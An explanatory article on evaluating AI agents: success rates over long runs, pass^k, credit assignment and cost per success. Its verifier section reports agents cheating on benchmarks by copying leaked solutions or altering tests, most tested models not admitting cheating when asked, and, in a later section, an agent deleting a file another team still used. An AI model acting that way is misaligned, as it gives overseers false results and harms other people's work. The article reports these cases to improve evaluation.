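# Why AI agents are harder to evaluate than single language models: credit assignment over long runs and hidden token costs

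## What an agent run is and why surveys call it hard to evaluate

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act repeatedly on an environment through tools. The environment may be a folder of code, a web browser or an airline's booking system. The tools are operations the software provides, such as opening a file, running a command or clicking a button. Researchers usually evaluate agents the way they evaluate language models, by setting a collection of tasks and counting the successes.

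A language model on its own is simple to evaluate. It receives one exam question and writes one answer, which an examiner marks. The mark applies to that answer, and the bill covers one question and one reply.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a program that reads dates. The program reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, but the customer meant 3 April. The agent reads the bug report, searches the code and, at step 12, edits a function unrelated to the bug. The tests still fail. It undoes the edit at step 20, reads further, changes the right function at step 31, runs the tests several more times and stops at step 40. The work is graded only at the end, using tests the agent has not seen, and every test passes. This result tells the developer that the bug is gone, but not whether the edit at step 12 wasted time or supplied the clue that led to the fix at step 31. The developer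 pays for all 40 steps in either case.

### The parts of a run

The harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It contains the control loop, the tools, any memory, the rules for retrying after an error and any helper agents. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build and test agents, describes one pass through the loop. The harness collects an observation from the environment and retrieves relevant information from memory. The model proposes an action. The harness checks the proposal, carries it out, and updates the environment and the memory before the next pass. A step is one model response and the tool result that follows it.

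A run is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or time-out, and its record is called the log, or trajectory. The verifier is the test or judge that decides whether the run succeeded. For the date bug, the verifier is the set of unseen tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, similarly gives agents real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub and runs tests to check their repairs. An outcome score depends only on how the run ended. The most common is the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes. Models read and write text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. Providers charge by the token, at prices that differ by token type.

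Researchers disagree about whether the harness is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, defines an agent as the model and the method that turns its output into actions, and excludes the harness. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) includes it ("LLM" stands for large language model). If a developer keeps the model but replaces the harness and the score rises, the higher score belongs to the same agent under the first definition but to a different agent under the second. The second definition fits what a benchmark measures, because a model needs a harness to carry out actions such as editing a file.

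"Long" is also ambiguous, and Chen and colleagues separate three properties that papers on agents often conflate. A long-horizon task requires many decisions in sequence. A long-context model can attend to many tokens at once. A system with long-term memory keeps information available from one step or session to a later one. Each can occur without the others. A model that answers one question about a 500-page contract needs a long context but takes only one step. A harness that summarises old steps and discards the originals can complete a 40-step repair with a short context, though it may lose a detail needed at step 31. A chatbot that remembers how a customer writes dates has long-term memory but may never perform a long task.

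On this definition, the horizon is a property of the task, not of the 40-step run. Another agent might repair the same bug in 15 steps, and the same agent might need 70 on another run. Evaluation problems that grow with length can therefore get worse either because the task requires more decisions or because the agent takes unnecessary steps.

Each step of a run also depends on those before it, unlike the questions on an exam. In a survey that contrasts single-pass reasoning with reasoning through interaction, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) model the agent's choice at each step as a function of everything it has observed, thought and done so far. A false belief about the date format at step 9 can shape every search and edit that follows. Some benchmarks avoid this dependence. In the original Mind2Web, a test of agents that use websites, the agent predicts the next action on a stored page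 and the prediction changes nothing, so an evaluator can mark each action against a recorded answer. Yehudai and colleagues point out that because a wrong action has no consequences in such a test, the test misses failures that build up from one mistake to the next. A live environment exposes those failures, but the evaluator no longer has a simple answer key for each step.

### Four complications

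Xu names four things that complicate agent evaluation: non-determinism, credit assignment over long runs, variable tools and environments, and hidden costs such as retries and context growth.

Non-determinism means that an agent can behave differently each time it attempts the same task, because the model samples its words at random from a range of likely ones. The ICLR blog post *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4, now an old model, completed about 61% of the tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all of eight attempts. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row on about 2% of them. The 25% therefore indicates that the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others only some of the time. Running each task once cannot distinguish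 the two groups.

Tools and environments also vary. A website changes its layout, a server times out, or a test passes once and then fails with no change to the code. If the date repair fails while the test server is down, the failure is weak evidence about the agent's ability.

More runs help with both problems. Repeating the date task 20 times gives an evaluator a better estimate of how often the agent succeeds, and repeating it under altered conditions shows how far the result depends on them. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, treat repeated runs mainly as a question of expense, since each additional trial of a complex task requires money and computing time.

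Credit assignment means working out how much each step or component contributed to the outcome. Repeating the run is not enough to do this. Twenty complete runs of the date task might give 13 passes and 7 failures, which would improve the evaluator's estimate of the success rate but not show how the edit at step 12 affected the outcome. The runs will also have taken different paths, so step 12 in one may have no equivalent in another.

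Token costs rise when the harness retries a failed command or sends the model an ever longer record of the work so far. These costs are hidden because the score doesn't include them. An agent that fixes the date bug on the first attempt gets the same pass as one that fixes it after five abandoned attempts.

### What the surveys offer as evidence

The surveys agree that a success rate is too coarse to explain failures, but their reasons differ. Mohammadi and colleagues compare evaluating a model to testing an engine, and evaluating an agent to testing a whole car under various driving conditions. They call task completion an essential measure but say it gives little detail about failures, especially when most models have low success rates. This problem comes more from the difficulty of the tasks than from the length of the runs. If ten agents fail nearly every task, their scores bunch near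 zero, and an agent that almost fixed a bug scores about the same as one that never found the right file. One remedy they list is a progress rate, which compares the agent's path with an expected one. They do not discuss how to work out what a given step contributed.

Chen and colleagues argue that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as runs get longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. The evidence for this is uneven, and much of it concerns faulty verifiers. The SWE-bench+ study re-examined successful repairs on SWE-bench by hand. In 32.67% of them, the solution was already in the bug report or its comments, and another 31.08% passed only because the tests were too weak. With both groups removed, the success rate of one leading system fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. These faults are serious, but they would damage a benchmark of one-step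 tasks just as badly.

The diagnostic method TRAJEVAL bears more closely on the thesis. It divided 16,758 logs of coding agents into stages and showed capable models finding the right code and then failing. A pass-or-fail result would not distinguish these runs from ones in which the model never found the code. Chen and colleagues also draw on research into training. Lightman and colleagues found that a reward model, which scores a language model's work during training, did significantly better on mathematics problems when people had marked every reasoning step than when they had marked only the final answer. Marking the steps required 800,000 human labels. The result may not carry over from written reasoning, where a reader can check each line, to a file search, whose value depends on what the agent does next. As Chen and colleagues describe them, none of these studies varies the length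 of the run while holding the kind of task fixed, which is the comparison the thesis most needs.

Chen and colleagues are also cautious about the remedy. They hypothesize that the people who build step-by-step signals for training and those who build them for evaluation may share the same mistaken idea of progress, so comparing the two sets of signals would not reveal the mistake. They know of no benchmark where anyone has demonstrated this.

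The first version of *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) said that scoring individual steps helps developers trace errors to their root causes, although insight across many runs remained hard to obtain. The 2026 version still says that such scoring can locate errors, but adds that most of these methods judge each action in isolation and overlook the dependencies between steps. It also states that causally attributing a difference in outcome to particular steps or decisions is "not yet possible".

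That statement is based on a review of software that developers use to monitor and test their agents. Seven of the eight products compared in the review can score individual steps, so the missing ability is telling whether a given step changed how the run ended. In the date bug example, an automated judge could correctly mark the edit at step 12 as wrong, since the edited function had no part in the fault, but that mark would not show whether the run would have ended differently without the edit. The statement describes tools available in 2026 and does not rule out finding the answer by experiment.

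The 2026 version adds the complaint that most benchmarks mix up the model's ability with the harness's design, and it calls for tests that vary one while holding the other fixed. Chen and colleagues consider this the most consequential open measurement problem in their field and report that none of the 1,547 papers they surveyed contains the controlled comparison that would settle it. This is also a credit assignment problem, but the credit has to be divided between the model and the harness instead of among the steps of a run.

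The surveys cover cost in less detail. Both versions of the survey by Yehudai and colleagues say that evaluators neglect it, citing Kapoor and colleagues (2024), and recommend tracking tokens, fees and running time. Yet the 2026 version's table comparing eight benchmarks has columns for data, environment, interface, metric and safety, but none for cost. Mohammadi and colleagues treat an agent's cost as something evaluators can estimate from its input and output tokens, because providers charge by usage. This works once the run is over and the tokens have been counted, but it doesn't help predict the count.

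Chen and colleagues don't discuss cost in their chapter on evaluation. In their planning chapter, they note that methods which search among many possible plans use the most computing power, and they promise to return to whether the extra computation is worthwhile in the evaluation chapter, but they never do. The planning chapter does include a useful comparison by Otani and colleagues (2026) between agents that plan a whole task in advance, replanning when necessary, and agents that reason afresh before every action. On tasks that involved calling tools to work with data, the two methods were equally accurate, but the agents that planned in advance used two to three times fewer tokens, a difference that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

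The *Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests many agents under common conditions, made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 a run. This average is useful for planning a budget, but it doesn't show how much the runs differed, which a developer who wants to fix date bugs needs to know.

### What Xu's formulas measure

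Xu's chapter on evaluation expresses the general complaints as about twenty formulas. In its notation, the agent produces a run with a certain number of steps for each task, and a verifier returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The formulas cover some of the four complications more than others.

| Complication that Xu names | Matching formula in the evaluation chapter |
|---|---|
| Non-determinism | Variance of success over repeated runs of a task |
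| Variable tools and environments | Average and worst-case success when conditions change |
| Long-horizon credit assignment | None |
| Hidden costs such as retries and context growth | Totals for tokens, money and tool calls, with no separate term for retries or context growth |

Several of the formulas do use the individual steps of a run. The loop rate is 1 minus the number of distinct actions or states divided by the number of steps. If the coding agent issues the same test command nine times in its 40 steps and repeats no other action, it has 32 distinct actions and a loop rate of 0.2. If the evaluator counts states instead, and the code had changed before each test, the rate is zero. The evaluator can't tell from either number whether the repeated tests helped.

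Plan adherence compares the agent's actions with a reference plan position by position. An agent that lists the files first and then follows the plan perfectly can score close to zero, because every later action is one place late. Tool selection accuracy requires someone to label the correct tool for every step, which presupposes a correct path. The recovery rate is the share of runs with at least one tool failure that still succeeded. It comes closest to connecting an event with a result, but it doesn't show whether a tool failure caused any of the other runs to fail. Xu acknowledges elsewhere in the survey that non-determinism makes it hard to attribute failures to specific components, but offers no measure of how much a step or component contributed.

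Xu recommends reporting the estimated cost "per successful completion", but the accompanying formula averages cost over all tasks, successful or not. It calculates each run's cost by multiplying the input and output tokens by their prices and adding the two amounts. Cost per task and cost per success can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose that agent A attempts 100 tasks for $100 and completes 50, while agent B attempts the same tasks for $60 and completes 20. Xu's formula gives $1.00 for A and $0.60 for B, so B looks cheaper. Dividing total spending by the number of successes gives $2.00 per completed task for A and $3.00 for B.

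The phrase could also have a third meaning, the average cost of the successful runs alone. Suppose A's 50 successes cost 40 cents each and its 50 failures, which run until the harness stops them, cost $1.60 each. The total is still $100. A report could correctly calculate A's cost as 40 cents per successful run, $1.00 per run or $2.00 per repaired bug. Only the $2.00 figure includes what the developer spent on failed runs for each bug repaired.

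Xu's totals include the cost of retries and of text the model reads repeatedly, as long as the log records every call, but they cannot show how much of the bill those items account for. The formula also has one price for input and one for output, although providers may charge less for input they have already processed.

### Two claims to test

Experiments can check two claims in the surveys' complaints. The first is that outcome scores give less information about each step as runs get longer. A coding agent's run gets a single pass or fail whether it took 4 steps or 400, so in a longer run more decisions share the same result. The claim would be weaker if a developer could learn most of what they want to know about the steps from a strict verifier or from enough runs.

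The second claim is that nobody can tell an agent's cost from its score or from the provider's price list. Otani and colleagues found that two methods with equal accuracy differed by a factor of two to three in tokens used, which supports the part about the score. The price list gives the charge per million tokens, but not the number of tokens a date repair will use. If that number turned out to vary little between runs, a few trials would be enough to predict the bill, and the difficulty would largely disappear.

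## What a pass or fail tells you as runs get longer

The simplest explanation of why long runs fail assumes that every step must succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent can't repair mistakes, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step run about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%.

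*Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) applies the formula to an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding suppliers to checking the delivery. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds 53% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 26% of the time. Ding and Wang attribute failures more to the environment than to the model, citing out-of-date stock lists and slow price servers, but the calculation is the same whatever the cause. They state that it assumes the steps succeed or fail independently and counts only first attempts.

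If runs worked like this, an evaluator could estimate the reliability of the steps from the outcome score. Given a 37% success rate on 100-step runs, the evaluator could take the hundredth root and conclude that the agent gets 99% of its steps right. The estimate would also be precise, since any score between 32% and 42% gives a figure between 98.9% and 99.1%. Evaluators could measure the reliability of an average step better with long runs than with short ones, which is the opposite of the surveys' complaint. The complaint therefore depends on how badly real runs violate the assumptions.

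### Half-lives and time horizons

Researchers have mostly tested the chain model by measuring task length in human working time instead of steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives people and agents the same tasks, mainly in software. It plots each agent's success rate against the time skilled people need and fits a curve. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

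The longest of these horizons grew smoothly in METR's original data, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some of METR's tasks take people eight hours or more, and an agent that attempts one receives a single pass or fail.

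Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that METR's early data fitted a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under this model, an agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

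The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. But METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, a ratio of at most 0.25.

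Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The two curves give very different success rates away from the 50% mark. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a k of 0.6 completes about 20% of four-hour tasks and 74% of 15-minute tasks. With a constant failure rate, it would complete about 6% and 84%.

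The curve may not support even this correction. Suppose that half the tasks in a collection are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. It completes 50% of the one-hour tasks and 41% of the two-hour tasks, although a constant failure rate would seem to predict 25% for the latter. The failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, yet it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that no curve of the kind that Hamilton or METR fitted, however well measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises as a task goes on.

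### Recovery, bottlenecks and collapse

Agents do repair mistakes. The coding agent in the date example made a wrong edit at step 12, undid it at step 20 and still passed. METR's researchers read the logs of failed runs for their 2025 paper and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

When an agent can repair its mistakes, its success rate doesn't show how often it makes them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, so it completes about 90% of 100-step runs. An agent that makes a mistake on 0.1% of its steps and never repairs one gets the same score. A developer would want to improve the first agent's accuracy and the second agent's ability to recover, but the success rate doesn't distinguish the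 two agents.

Failures can also cluster at one stage. If 99 steps of a run are nearly certain to succeed and the remaining one succeeds 37% of the time, the agent completes about 37% of its runs. Taking the hundredth root of 37% gives an estimate of 99% per step, which is too low for 99 of the steps and far too high for the other. Bug repairs seem to have such bottlenecks, since capable models in the TRAJEVAL logs found the right code and then failed.

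The steps are also not independent. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. The same model could make a profit in most runs and collapse in others, for example after wrongly assuming that a delivery had arrived. Agents that went off course in this way rarely recovered. When errors cluster like this, the chain formula gives far too low a success rate. If an agent collapses at the start of one run in ten and otherwise makes no mistakes, it gets 90% of its steps right and completes 90% of its runs, whatever their length. If the steps were independent, the same 90% accuracy would produce one success in about 38,000 runs of 100 steps.

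The chain formula, pⁿ, still describes some tasks well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) collected 10,664 runs and compared three formulas for how success declines with length. The chain formula fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success followed a threshold pattern, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length and then dropping sharply. Software generated these tasks, and a generator can repeat one kind of step to any length. Fixing a bug mixes searching, editing and testing, so these results are weaker evidence about ordinary agent work than about generated tasks.

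Zhao varied the length of a task while keeping the kind of task fixed, a comparison missing from the evidence in Chen and colleagues' survey. The task was a chain of simple sums in which each result feeds into the next, so a program can check every step. Zhao gave the open model Qwen3-8B 100 such chains, eight times each, in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps.

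In these experiments, p depended on n. Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and the loss was uneven. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B at its recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Each model wrote out the whole chain in one response without tools, so these were steps of written reasoning rather than steps in an agent run. An agent's input also grows as it works, so a similar effect is plausible, but the experiments don't test for one.

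Zhao's mathematical result applies more widely. Suppose an evaluator knows only whether each run finished correctly, and longer tasks have lower success rates. The early steps may be harder in the longer tasks, or they may be just as easy and the extra steps may account for all the additional failures. Zhao proves that whenever an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, the second explanation can fit the final results perfectly, even if the first is true. Collecting more final results therefore can't settle which explanation is right, but the evaluator can test them by recording whether each run is still correct at step 24. Zhao's result supports the surveys' first claim, that an outcome score reveals less about each step as runs get longer.

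### One bit per run

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the agent passes 90% of the time, a result carries about half a bit on average, because the evaluator could usually have guessed it. Identifying the first wrong step takes 5.3 bits if there are 40 equally likely candidates and 8.6 bits if there are 400.

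Many bits are needed even to compare two agents. Suppose that agent A completes 50% of tasks and agent B completes 55%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two equal agents (the significance level). The number of runs needed for each agent is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

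The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The second bracket adds the random variation in the two agents' results, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap of ten points would take only about 385 runs per agent.

This formula doesn't include the length of the run, so tasks of 4 steps and 400 steps require the same number of runs. In this respect, long runs are harder to evaluate only because they are more expensive. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 a run, the 3,120 runs for both agents would cost about $5,700, and much longer runs would cost far more. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for analysing agent logs, says that evaluators can afford relatively few repetitions of long tasks, so final scores are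 vulnerable to chance.

Long tasks are also scarce. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and had measured human times for only five of them. If an agent passed about half of 31 tasks, with one run each, its pass rate would have a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way. Adding tasks is expensive because people have to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

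Giving both agents the same tasks, called pairing, reduces the number of runs needed to compare them. If A and B attempt different tasks, one may score higher because it happened to get easier ones. With pairing, the comparison depends only on the tasks that one agent completes and the other fails. The fewer of these there are, the less random variation obscures the five-point difference.

| Share of tasks that only one agent completes | Tasks needed, with one run per agent on each |
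|---|---|
| 50% (results unrelated) | about 1,560 |
| 25% | about 780 |
| 15% | about 460 |

In the middle row, B alone completes 15% of the tasks and A alone completes 10%. Pairing works well when both agents find the same tasks difficult, and less well when they have different strengths. It cannot remove the randomness in an agent's repeated attempts at one task.

### Success on every attempt

One measure that addresses that randomness is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. (Pass@k requires only one success.) An evaluator with more than k runs of a task can estimate pass^k as the fraction of groups of k runs in which every run passed. The date task had 13 passes in 20 runs, which form 190 pairs. Both runs passed in 78 of those pairs, so pass^2 for that task is about 41%.

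Agents with the same success rate can have very different values of pass^k. If an agent always completes half of its tasks and never completes the rest, its success rate and its pass^2 are both 50%. If another agent has a 50% chance of completing any task on each run, its success rate is also 50%, but its pass^2 is 25%. A company that needs the same job done every night would prefer the first agent and could assign someone else the tasks it always fails. METR's agents are closer to the first pattern. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

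Repeated runs also give some evidence of how the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, passing a one-hour task four times in a row is as hard as completing four hours of the same work. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of four straight passes should then be a quarter of its ordinary time horizon. In an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao also cites, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this implies that the failure rate rises during a task, whereas Hamilton's curve suggested that it falls. But this inference is valid only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, and in the experiments with sums they were not. Like the success rate, pass^k uses only the final results, so it cannot show which step went wrong.

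### When the verifier is wrong

All these calculations assume that a pass means success. The SWE-bench+ audit cast doubt on nearly two-thirds of the passes it examined, because of leaked solutions or weak tests. Weak tests can pass a program that is still broken. Where the solution had leaked, the agent may well have fixed the program, but the pass doesn't show whether it could have found a solution itself. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, had a cruder flaw. In some of its tasks the right outcome is to leave the customer's booking unchanged, so it counted some empty responses as successes.

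More runs don't correct such errors. Suppose that weak tests accept one failed repair in five. Agents that truly fix 50% and 55% of bugs will then score 60% and 64%. The gap shrinks from five points to four, so detecting it takes about 2,300 runs per agent instead of 1,560. The better agent still ranks higher, because the tests accept the same share of failed repairs from both.

Cheating can make a worse agent score higher than a better one. An agent that honestly fixes 45% of bugs and passes the tests on a fifth of the rest by cheating scores 56%, ahead of an honest agent that fixes 50%. An agent that can search files and edit code may be able to find the solution or change the tests, while a model answering an exam question without tools can't look up the answer.

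The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US agency NIST, built a tool to search its past evaluation logs for cheating. One kind it reports is solution contamination, in which an agent passes by using information the evaluators did not intend it to have. Examples include runs on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had screened for faulty tasks. Human reviewers confirmed each reported case, but CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others.

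The rate of cheating varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Evaluators therefore can't assume the same error for every agent. They also can't simply subtract these figures from a model's score on another benchmark, where the opportunities to cheat may be different.

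Cheating also depends on the kind of task and the instructions. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents working in teams that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy, 33% of the agents cheated.

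### Whether users need more than the result

The customer with the date bug wants correct dates and doesn't care what happened at step 12. One could therefore argue that evaluators should build better verifiers and run more trials, and that they don't need credit assignment. This argument is sound when the purpose is to rank finished systems and the verifier is trustworthy. Suppose two agents attempt the same 1,000 bugs, the tests are strict, and future bugs will be similar. A buyer who cares only about success should choose the agent that fixes more bugs, and knowing which steps mattered would not change that choice.

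The argument is weaker when an agent reaches the right result by a bad route. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A verifier that measured only free space would have passed the run. The evaluator could also check that the other team's files are still there, which would make the damage part of the outcome. Such checks work for any harm the evaluator foresees that is still visible at the end. They don't work if the agent copied a solution from the comments on a bug report, because the final code can be identical to code an agent worked out itself.

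That difference matters on the next task, which may have no solution to copy. An agent that copied nothing can also fail on new tasks. METR's 2025 paper found that agents struggled in "messier" environments, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to seek out information. A buyer whose work has these features needs to know how the agent passed tidier tasks.

Partial progress is easier to include in an outcome score. In the date task, an evaluator can test separately whether the agent found the right function, corrected it and left other features intact, and give credit for each. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found the pattern of decline easier to see in its three streaming tasks than in its agent task, which gave only a single pass or fail at each length. But someone has to decide in advance which intermediate results count as progress, which is difficult when there are many ways to do the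 work.

Pilditch and colleagues examined a run of this open-ended kind, in which an agent had to conduct a machine-learning study and write it up. The agent made 554 tool calls and delegated work to helper agents 79 times. The log recorded mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sign of a sustained stage of developing hypotheses, which they consider arguably necessary for good science. The developer could not have identified this gap from a low mark for the finished paper.

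Outcome scores are least useful for diagnosis. Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited runs, the developer of the coding agent would learn only that it fixes the date bug exactly 65% of the time. To raise that figure, the developer might change the search tool, the instructions, the retry rule or the model. Outcome scores don't show which change to try first. They can test each one, but detecting a five-point improvement takes more than a thousand runs of each version if the runs aren't paired.

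## What it means for one step to be responsible for the result

The term "credit assignment" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. Training makes the actions that earned the reward more likely, which requires identifying those actions.

The simplest answer is to give every step the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment by Zhang (2026), explains how GRPO, a common training method, does this. GRPO runs a task several times and compares each run's reward with the average. The date task had 13 passes in 20 runs, an average reward of 0.65, so every step of a passing run would get a credit of 0.35 and every step of a failing run −0.65. The wrong edit at step 12 would get the same 0.35 as the correct edit at step 31. *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, by Huo, Xing and colleagues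 (2026), points out that this can reinforce useless steps in successful runs and suppress useful steps in failed ones.

Training can tolerate many such mistakes because it averages over many runs. If wrong edits occur more often in failures than in passes, their average credit will be lower. An evaluator who wants to explain one failure can't rely on that average.

Explaining a run's result and training an agent also need different answers about which steps to credit. Suppose an agent correctly guesses the customer's date format without reading the bug report. The guess explains why the run passed, but training shouldn't encourage guessing.

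### The chance of success at each step

The state, s, is everything at a given moment that affects what happens next, including the code, the files, the servers and the text the model will read. The state's value, V(s), is the chance that the agent will succeed if it continues from there. V depends on the agent as well as the state, since a stronger agent may fix code that a weaker one can't. A step's credit is the value after the step minus the value before it.

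Suppose the coding agent has to fix a program that rounds invoice totals incorrectly, and starts with a 70% chance of success. At step 21 it corrects the rounding, but the program can't run because the agent has already deleted a function it needs. Steps not shown in the table don't change V.

| Step | V before | V after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: edits the wrong file | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
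| 11: notices and undoes the edit | 0.30 | 0.65 | +0.35 |
| 18: deletes a needed function | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.60 |
| 25: submits the work, which fails | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The credits sum to −0.70, which is the final value of 0 minus the starting value of 0.70. They always sum to this difference because each step starts at the value where the last one ended. In a successful run, the credits would sum to 0.30.

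Step 6 is responsible if we choose the earliest mistake, and step 18 if we choose the largest drop in V. Step 18 better explains this failure, because the agent had already undone the wrong edit and recovered nearly all of its original chance of success. The developer should still care about step 6, since on another run the agent might not correct the mistake.

Researchers have adopted several such rules. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) selects the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired, which rules out step 6. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) selects the last step at which redoing the decision could still rescue the run. That would be step 18 with a modest number of reruns, but with enough reruns to distinguish a 5% chance from zero, it would be the final submission, which no developer would call the cause.

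In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) mark three points rather than one in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were about steps 7, 12 and 16. The researchers acknowledge identifying the second point in hindsight. An agent that still had a 30% chance of recovering at step 12 and then failed would look the same as one that had no chance.

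### Choices, luck and missing information

A step contains both the agent's action and the tool's response, so a change in V can reflect a bad choice or bad luck. Let Q(s, a) be the chance of success after the agent chooses action a in state s, but before the tool responds. The credit then splits into two parts:

V(after) − V(before) = [Q(s, a) − V(before)] + [V(after) − Q(s, a)]

The first bracket, called the advantage, compares the chosen action with the agent's average choice in the same state. The second bracket measures the luck in the tool's response. If the agent sensibly tries to install a package but the download server times out, V might fall from 0.70 to 0.50 even though the advantage is zero.

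The advantage is useful to both trainers and evaluators. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from how much training changed the model's probability of producing each token, and uses the estimate to find errors in finished runs. The paper notes that the advantage separates the quality of an action from the difficulty of the situation, since an agent in a hard situation can choose well and still be likely to fail.

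An evaluator with missing information can also blame the wrong step. Suppose a data file was corrupt before the run began, so the agent never had more than a 10% chance of success. At step 9 the agent opens the file and discovers this. An evaluator who estimates the chance of success from the log alone might lower the estimate from 70% to 10% at step 9 and blame that step. An evaluator with the full state would see that opening the file didn't change the agent's chance of success.

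A step can also reduce V without being a mistake. If the bug report named the wrong file, the edit at step 6 would still lower V by 0.40, but the agent would have had good reason to make it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) therefore judges errors by what the agent knew at the time. Zhang likewise separates bad decisions from missing information and from sensible exploration that happened to find nothing, and notes that most methods for assigning credit don't make this distinction.

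### Testing the definition of a decisive error

Another approach is to hold a step responsible if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call such a mistake a decisive error. They keep everything before the mistake unchanged, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and allow later actions to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

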